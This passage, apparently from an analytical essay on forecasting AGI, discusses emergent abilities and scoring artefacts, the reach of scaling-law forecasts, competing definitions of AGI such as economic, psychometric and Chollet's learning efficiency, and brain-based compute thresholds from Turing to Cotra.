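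One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 10²³, five times as much. On another test, Word in Context, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design as GPT-3 and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The developers could not have told from the flat results whether more compute would help.

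The same ability can also require different amounts of compute in different models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger models, trained with more compute, did not. They suggest better training data and changes to the architecture as possible reasons. Training a model to write out its working began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3, without that training, needed about 3,500 times as much compute to add numbers of four or five digits.

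### The reply from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns a point only if it gets all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 50% to 80% lifts the success rate only from 0.1% to 11%, but a smaller increase, from 80% to 95%, lifts it from 11% to 60%. On a test with 100 such tasks, the model at 50% would probably score zero, and its later progress would look like a sudden leap.

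"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. It compared four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger when only a fully correct answer counted, but the improvement was smooth when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

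Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, where other researchers had labelled many abilities as emergent. More than 92% of those labels came from two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranked the right option first. Schaeffer's team also produced apparent jumps deliberately by changing what counted as success. Small image-recognition models improved smoothly at reading single handwritten digits, but seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when they had to read several digits without a mistake.

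The reply explains why smooth progress can look sudden, but a forecaster may care about the very result that looks sudden. A bridge design with one fatal error, for example, is unusable even if the rest of it is correct. Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that strict scoring could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict how large a model had to be before its score rose.

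To predict whether a model will be able to do a task, a forecaster has to know how many steps the task takes and how reliable the model must be at each one. For a 50% chance of success, a model needs to get each step right 93% of the time if there are ten steps, 99.3% if there are 100, and 99.93% if there are 1,000. Each tenfold increase in steps cuts the allowable error rate per step to about a tenth.

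The arithmetic also shows what this costs in compute. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on each step, −ln p, falls as a power law in model size. With compute C in place of size, and constants k and a, this becomes −ln p = k × C^(−a). The chance of getting all n steps right is then exp(−n × k × C^(−a)), which reaches one half when

C = (n × k / ln 2)^(1/a).

If a is 0.5, an invented value, a forecaster who is wrong about the number of steps by a factor of ten is wrong about the compute by a factor of 100, or nearly three years at fivefold annual growth. If a is 0.25, the error in compute is a factor of 10,000, or almost six years. Nobody has counted the steps in a scientist's or a manager's job, and different people would divide the work differently.

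The steps also aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model can repair a mistake if it checks its work, but it may get every later step wrong if it misreads the question. The forecaster would need to know how often each happens.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring method can show gradual improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two exam-style benchmarks by the probability they gave to the correct answer, but performance still began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain value. This does not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who limited their claim to previously reported cases and wrote that language models may still have emergent abilities.

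Chance also affects which abilities appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten versions of each model size in the open Pythia family, with a different random seed for each version. At the smaller sizes, some versions learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten learned to do it, but at different points in training. So when an ability is near the limit of what a model can learn, even someone who knew the exact compute could predict only the probability that the ability would appear.

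Researchers can forecast jumps in ability in simple settings. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes training runs on small artificial languages in which early signals predicted when an ability would appear. To check for false alarms, the study included runs in which the ability could not develop. One simple signal gave no false alarms in ten such runs on easy languages, but gave false alarms in all ten on a language designed to mislead it. A combination of signals that matched the mechanism behind the ability gave none in either case. Researchers don't know the corresponding mechanisms for most cognitive work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable jumps in ability are, and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

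### How far ahead benchmark forecasts reach

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores fell, rose before falling, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. The results also depended on details of the set-up. For example, one common-sense benchmark followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two sets of experiments, and they think better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties.

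Loss is a better guide to ability when models are trained on the same text. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), such models have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size or architecture, although the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly between tasks. The link is weak across models from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this with their ranking on six hard benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.81 when they instead measured how well each model predicted the steps of worked solutions to the benchmark problems.

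Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss altogether. From 130 training runs at Apple, they found that benchmark accuracy Q follows

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where A and α differ by benchmark. They fitted this to the cheaper runs and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was about two percentage points. Predicting a form of loss first and then converting it to accuracy made the errors about three times as large, because mistakes in the first stage carried over into the second.

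The method needs models that already have some of the ability. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, and they found the forecasts reliable only above an amount of compute that differed by task. The training text also mattered. Models trained on general web pages alone, without the added code and mathematics, still scored at chance on coding and mathematics, even though their compute budgets were similar to those of the other models.

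Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to predict how often the largest Pythia model would solve school mathematics problems. Their forecasts from compute were reliable only if they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The successful forecast in this literature that spans the largest gap in compute is OpenAI's for GPT-4. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a coding benchmark from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, though results on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

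The table converts these distances into time at fivefold growth a year.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Distance in compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks | 6.7 times | 14 months |
| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy later in a training run | 18 times | 22 months |
| Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) | Success on school mathematics | About 100 times | 34 months |
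| OpenAI, for GPT-4 | Average performance on a coding benchmark | 1,000 times | 52 months |

These methods are improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve. Such forecasts can help a company plan its next model, but each is for a known benchmark, and most rely on smaller models that can already do part of it. AGI has no agreed benchmark, and every existing model may still perform no better than chance on some of the abilities it requires.

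### Parameter count and training compute as measures

For several years, a model's size was a fair guide to its ability, because developers built most language models in much the same way. That link weakened when Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size. Sparse models, also known as mixtures of experts, weakened it further, because each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. Two models can therefore have the same number of parameters while one does ten times as much computation per token as the other.

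Training compute works better in both cases because it counts the operations a developer used. But the scaling laws above describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with much more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. An operation in this stage doesn't have the same effect as one in pretraining, so two models trained with the same total compute can differ greatly in ability. Ho and colleagues found that every model to advance the frontier of their index after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type that depends heavily on this later training.

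*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the stages after pretraining matter. It used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, this upper limit stayed nearly the same over time. On difficult mathematics it kept rising, so the same pretraining compute supported better results as methods improved. Models that had only been pretrained were close to the limit on a knowledge test, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following.

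The results from Zhang and colleagues are also the best evidence that compute helps predict a model's potential. Among pretrained models, one trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than one trained with less, but the upper limit after further training rose consistently with compute. However, Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only within the range of compute they had already observed, and they caution that a new kind of training could raise the limit.

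Developers can also spend compute after training, while the model is answering. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If a computer can check the answers, repeated attempts turn a weak model into a fairly strong one without more training. The number of attempts also changes the shape of the scaling law. In the Pythia experiments on school mathematics, the fitted curve for a single attempt levels off at a success rate of about 14%, however much compute goes into training. The curve for 100 attempts has practically no ceiling. Newer models solve nearly all such problems at the first attempt, so the 14% ceiling came from one family of models and its training rather than from the task.

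Commercial models now come with a setting for how much compute they use to answer. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 at its standard and highest settings and found a 7.8-point difference on an index of the balance between its reasoning and coding skills. Both settings use the same trained model, so they are a single point on a chart of training compute.

Effective compute is meant to fix part of this, but researchers need a measure of capability to work out how much extra compute a better method is equivalent to. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model of AI progress is built on effective compute, made this point in an August 2026 update. It called the idea that a single number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught", and its website now shows the ECI by default. Using the ECI again raises the question of whether the steps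 on its scale are equal.

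## What would count as general intelligence

Even if a forecaster knew exactly which abilities a given amount of compute would produce, they would still have to decide which of those abilities add up to AGI. Sarma and colleagues list eight kinds of definition. Most describe the work or the thinking a system can do, but one describes its effects on the economy and society once people use it.

### One system, five definitions

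A hypothetical AI system has no body and works through a computer. It writes software, drafts contracts and keeps accounts better than most professionals, and it can do about 90% of the tasks in any office job. It can't retain what it learns from one day to the next. It can solve an unfamiliar puzzle, but only after many more attempts than a person needs. Its developer finished it last month, and few companies use it yet.

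OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* applies this definition to a recent model. Whether the imagined system qualifies depends on which work counts. It can do 90% of office work, but if office jobs earn 40% of all wages, that is only about 36% of paid work, which isn't most of it. If only office work counts, the system qualifies, unless needing a daily briefing means that it isn't autonomous.

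Under another definition, which many expert surveys use, machines must be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This definition covers whole professions, so a machine working as a lawyer would have to remember what a client said last month, and one working as a manager would have to learn how a team works. If the missing 10% of tasks includes something essential to every job, a system can do most office work and still be unable to carry out any profession.

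*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Storing new memories is one of the ten, and the imagined system can't do it, so it can score at most 90%.

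The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. He thinks doing well at a familiar task proves little, because the developers may have supplied the skill themselves. His benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple games without instructions and compares its number of moves with a person's. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the score is the person's number of moves divided by the model's, squared, so a model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1%.

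Some forecasters focus instead on the effects of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody could say whether a system was transformative until people had used it for some time.

| Definition | Is the imagined system AGI? | What a forecaster would have to plot |
|---|---|---|
| Economically valuable work | Only if physical work doesn't count | Share of wages paid for work that AI does better |
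| Most human professions | No | Number of professions AI can carry out in full |
| Psychometric profile | No, 90% at most | Score on tests of ten abilities |
| Skill at learning new tasks | No | Moves or examples needed, compared with a person |
| Effects on the world | Too early to say | Economic growth, or the share of work that AI has taken over |

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sets out several levels instead of a single threshold. It grades systems by how well they perform compared with people, and separately by whether their abilities are narrow or general. A general system doesn't need physical skills, but it must be able to learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it. The paper placed the language models of its day at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". The next level, "Competent AGI", requires performing at least as well as the median skilled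 adult, and comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

A scale of levels lets researchers report progress without declaring that AGI has or hasn't arrived, but a forecaster still has to choose which level to forecast. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the framework treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed five degrees of generality instead, which gives a forecaster even more thresholds to choose from.

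### Several meanings

The term "AGI" is ambiguous, so two forecasters who use it in different senses can give dates twenty years apart and both be right. They can resolve the disagreement by saying what they mean, although they may then find that they were answering different questions.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the problem is more basic, because people who use the term aren't all talking about the same thing. Task performance, a psychometric profile and learning efficiency are different quantities, so they can't be estimates of the same one. People also use the word "intelligence" partly as praise. Someone who says that a system isn't really intelligent may accept every test result but deny that those results are what matters, and more evidence about the system won't settle that disagreement.

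To show the effect, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it under each family of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under *Levels of AGI*, the psychometric definition and Chollet's. Whether it held under the economic definition was unclear because evidence that AI was replacing workers was lacking.

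One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, and some of the evidence quickly became outdated. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the hidden puzzles in Chollet's benchmark series. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored over 90% on both of the older benchmarks in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The central argument still holds, because a better puzzle score changes the answer under only one definition.

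### No sharp boundary

Even if everyone agreed on what general intelligence means, its boundary could still be blurred. Philosophers call this vagueness and illustrate it with an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. One grain is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. But repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either.

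Even if everyone agreed that AGI means a system that can do a wide range of jobs, the boundary would be vague. A system that can do one job out of a thousand is not AGI, and one that can do all thousand surely is, but no single additional job seems to make the difference. Replacing "a wide range" with "more than half" sets an exact number of jobs, but someone still has to decide what counts as being able to do each job, such as how many mistakes an AI accountant may make.

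Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases, and two of their answers have different consequences for the date of AGI. According to epistemicism, a sharp boundary exists but nobody can find it. Some particular job, perhaps the 412th, would turn a system into AGI. AGI would therefore have an exact date, and a forecast of that date would be either right or wrong, but nobody could check it, even long afterwards. No amount of research could remove all of a forecaster's uncertainty about the threshold.

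Supervaluationism holds that a sentence with a vague term is true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose reasonable lines for AGI run from 300 to 700 jobs, and AI reaches 300 at the start of 2028 and 700 at the end of 2032. "AGI arrived in 2030" is then neither true nor false, because it is right for some of the lines and wrong for the rest. "AGI arrived between 2028 and 2032" is true, because it is right for all of them. On this view, the most precise correct answer is a five-year period, and a forecaster who names a single year is claiming more than anyone could know.

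### Abilities that advance unevenly

A precise definition of AGI can still mislead a forecaster if it combines several abilities into one number. The table tracks invented scores for five abilities on a scale from 0 to 100. AGI requires a score of 80.

| Ability | Score today | Gain per year | Years until it reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Planning | 70 | 10 | 1 |
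| Vision | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| Learning on the job | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| **Average of the five** | **60** | | **2.8** |

The average reaches 80 in less than three years, when the system's score for learning on the job is still only 24. If AGI needs all five abilities, it arrives more than eleven years after the average reaches 80.

Judging a system by its weakest ability sets a standard that most people would fail. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, on ten mental faculties including attention, reasoning and social cognition. The comparison would produce a profile rather than a single score. One profile the paper describes is that of a system above the human median on all ten faculties.

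If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would score at or above the median on all of them. The real figure is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties would raise it to only about one in eleven. A system can therefore fall short of this standard and still be more evenly capable than most of the people in the sample. Burnell and colleagues also describe a stricter profile, in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which almost nobody would match.

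### Extending the Hendrycks score to 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and the component scores add up to those totals. In August 2026 their website still listed only these two models, so any trend line has only two points to fit.

The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate, it would reach 100% in early 2029. Extending the component scores in the same way gives a very different forecast.

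| Component (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Year its own line reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already there |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already there |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 2029 |
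| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |

Three components didn't improve at all between the two models. If each component continues at its own pace, the total levels off at 77% in 2032 and never reaches AGI. A third of the 30-point gain came from reading, writing and mathematics, where later models can't add to the total because GPT-5 already has full marks.

Neither forecast deserves much trust. A component that did not improve between two models may improve sharply in the next, and developers work hardest on weaknesses that hold back their products. But someone who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect a problem. If every other component reached its maximum while memory storage stayed at zero, the total would be 90%, a level the straight line passes in spring 2028. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely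 limited what it could do, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) changes the type of average so that weak abilities lower the score more. In an ordinary average, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, falls further when some scores are low, and the harmonic mean falls further still. GPT-5 gets 58% on the ordinary average (a point higher than the published total), 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over the whole range of means from ordinary to harmonic. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. A straight line through those two values reaches 100% in 2036, compared with around the start of 2029 for the ordinary average.

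The geometric mean depends heavily on how a zero score is handled. A single zero would make the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. Had that number been a thousand times larger, GPT-5's geometric mean would have doubled. Fourati also simulated a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average is three points higher, but its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. A forecaster's choice of average therefore determines much of the curve's shape, since the same progress can look gradual on one average and sudden on another.

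Whether GPT-5 scores zero on memory depends on what counts as part of the system. *Cognis* (2026) describes a memory store that developers can attach to a language model. With it, GPT-5 answered 90.6% of questions correctly on LongMemEval, a test of memory for past conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues define memory storage more broadly, to include recalling a film or a newly learned procedure. They also regard fetching facts from an outside database as a workaround that conceals the missing ability.

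Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. If add-on memory earned GPT-5 nine of the ten points, its total would rise to 66%, putting the same model about nine months further along the trend line.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt whether a bomb had exploded, and its use immediately affected the war. They expect AGI to have neither property.

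One argument about how to define AGI starts from the reason people care about it, which is its expected effect on the world. A definition, however, has to describe the system itself, because nobody knows a system's effects when its developer releases it. What a system can do is only loosely connected to those effects. Companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise their work before a capable system makes them more productive, and governments have to write rules for it. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to have their full effect. So businesses and governments have nothing to act on when a company announces that it has built AGI, and people can judge only later whether that system changed the world.

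When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. The phrase "most economically valuable work" therefore covers different work before and after automation, so a threshold based on it moves as AI improves.

The historical comparison only partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which factories in the United States took two to four decades to become more productive after they began adopting electricity. But software spreads faster than wiring. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help companies to adopt it. This makes a delay of decades less certain, but it doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan, because having many users doesn't necessarily raise productivity.

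Some capabilities also matter before anyone adopts them widely. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended computer systems and exploit them largely by itself, and the company has restricted those abilities to a small group of vetted users. One such system in the wrong hands could do great damage. But this is a single skill, and an AI could have it without being AGI under any of the definitions above. It gives governments much more reason to watch for particular dangerous abilities than to want a date for AGI.

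### Who says AGI has arrived

Judging by breadth alone, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in 2023 that AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were clumsy but general, since they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, also gives the views of two researchers who championed AGI long before it was fashionable. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, let alone the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who has used GPT-6 Astra, says it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

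OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the most prominent claim when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, saying it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun, though he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

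The launch results are mixed evidence that Astra meets the charter's definition. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step work. These are large gains in the kind of work the charter describes, but a system that fails about two in five office tasks has not clearly outperformed the people paid to do them.

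The case is stronger on Chollet's definition. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve all 135 of its games, and every leading model scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% by July, and Alberto said that a line through the scores would reach the top by the end of the year. Astra scored 99.9% in September. It used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

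That score came from a set-up in which Astra kept its internal reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. Astra's position on the chart depends on which set-up is the fairer test. People remember their own reasoning as they play, which favours the higher figure, but the standard set-up allows a fairer comparison between models from different companies.

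Alberto's rough extrapolation turned out to be right about ARC-AGI-3, and if anything too cautious. It didn't settle when AGI would arrive, because the organisation that runs the benchmark denies that a perfect score would prove AGI. The benchmark's games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but made the same objection, predicting many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

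### Clear cases and windows

AGI is a vague term, but it still has clear cases. A chess program is clearly not AGI, while a system that could learn and do any job as well as the best people in it, for years and without special help, clearly would be. A forecaster can estimate when it will first be unclear whether a system is AGI and when a system will first clearly be AGI, and give the period between the two as a window. That is enough for many purposes, such as a government's decision about whether to prepare within ten years.

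Faster progress also brings the dates for different definitions closer together, for the same reason that a steep trend makes an error in the threshold matter less. If the most lenient and strictest definitions are a factor of 1,000 apart, cutting the doubling time from six months to three shrinks the gap between their dates from five years to two and a half. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up rose from under 1% to 62.7% within six months, so thresholds of 20% and 60% would have been passed less than six months apart. Sarma and colleagues also find that forecasts have moved earlier under every definition they examined, though the dates remain far apart.

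This reply works best for definitions that differ only in how much of the same ability they require. It works less well for a definition that requires something the trend doesn't measure, such as the memory storage on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Definitions based on economic effects also depend on how quickly companies and governments change the way they work, so a shorter doubling time for AI's abilities narrows that gap only if adoption speeds up as well.

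## Estimating the threshold in computing power

Forecasters who extrapolate computing power need a threshold in the same units, but no definition of AGI includes one. Many have based it on the human brain, the one system that everyone accepts as generally intelligent. If the brain performs a certain number of operations, a trend line shows when machines will be able to perform as many. Estimates of the threshold range from the memory of a 1990s home computer to the computation done by every nervous system in the history of life.

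### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

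Turing reached this figure by starting from estimates of the brain's storage, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He leaned towards the low end and left out most of the storage because he guessed that it held visual impressions, which a typed conversation hardly needs. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. He thought machines were probably fast enough already and that the main difficulty would be writing the program. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years could write one of about the right size.

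Computers had the storage Turing predicted by the date he gave, but no program of that time could pass his test. Supercomputers had eight times his figure by 1990, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), and home computers reached it by about 2000.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first clear success, from 1,023 games of up to five minutes with students and online workers. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, was picked 56% of the time. At 16 bits per parameter, the LLaMa model takes up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, thousands of times Turing's figure. A smaller model might also have passed, so the result doesn't show how much storage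 the game requires.

Turing's prediction set a lower bar, which a machine meets if interrogators pick it as the human at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met it even without the persona, at 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, nearly met it among the online workers, at 27%. Some people chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

Jones and Bergen call the game a test of humanlikeness and don't regard passing it as decisive evidence of intelligence. Interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Ignorance was one of the best clues that a witness was human, so GPT-4.5 had to avoid displaying much of its knowledge. A machine passed the test 25 years late, and the result didn't show whether it could do most human jobs or learn new ones.

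### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec based his threshold on speed. He started with the retina because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling by volume gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

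The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated its chess hardware at 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check was weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

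Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his threshold and dates had changed over the years.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | Basis | Expected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | A project on the scale of Apollo, in about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | The same | A supercomputer, in about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer, by 2020 or 2030 |
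| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |

Between the last two rows, Moravec's threshold rose tenfold and the price he allowed fell tenfold. His forecast therefore required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, yet the date hardly moved because prices had started to fall faster. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed that the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Those machines did about 10⁶ operations a second, a millionth of Moravec's lowest estimate.

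Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second in the early 2000s and 10¹⁴ in 2005. Around that time, Moravec's company Seegrid was building self-steering vehicles whose computers he compared to a guppy's brain. The lack of human-level AI by then doesn't refute him, since he had predicted that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. His price forecast was close. In 2022, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card did about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second and cost $1,599, and ChatGPT appeared the same year. But the model behind ChatGPT ran in data centres, and training it took far more computation than a single card could supply.

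Ray Kurzweil adopted Moravec's approach in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, with a more cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations a second for one brain. Japan's K computer passed that speed in 2011. That year, the best program in the leading image-recognition competition still got about a quarter of the photographs wrong, even with five guesses at each.

Kurzweil also predicted a "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he got the date. He estimated that all living human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations a second, and expected the world to be adding that much computing power every year by the early 2030s. He dated the singularity to the mid-2040s because he expected yearly production to be a billion times greater by then. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the transformation should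 require that billionfold increase, which adds more than a decade to the forecast.

Kurzweil himself argued from the steepness of the trend that if his estimate of the brain's computing power was a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later. He also knew that hardware wouldn't be enough. He expected the software to come from scanning and modelling the brain, but the language models of the 2020s learned mainly from text.

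### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec's and Kurzweil's thresholds include the computing power needed to run a mind, but not to train one. At Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain does about 10²³ operations as it matures over its first 32 years (about a billion seconds). OpenAI used about that many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was not AGI. Either Moravec's figure is too low, or machines learn less from each operation than people do, or a lifetime is the wrong period to count.

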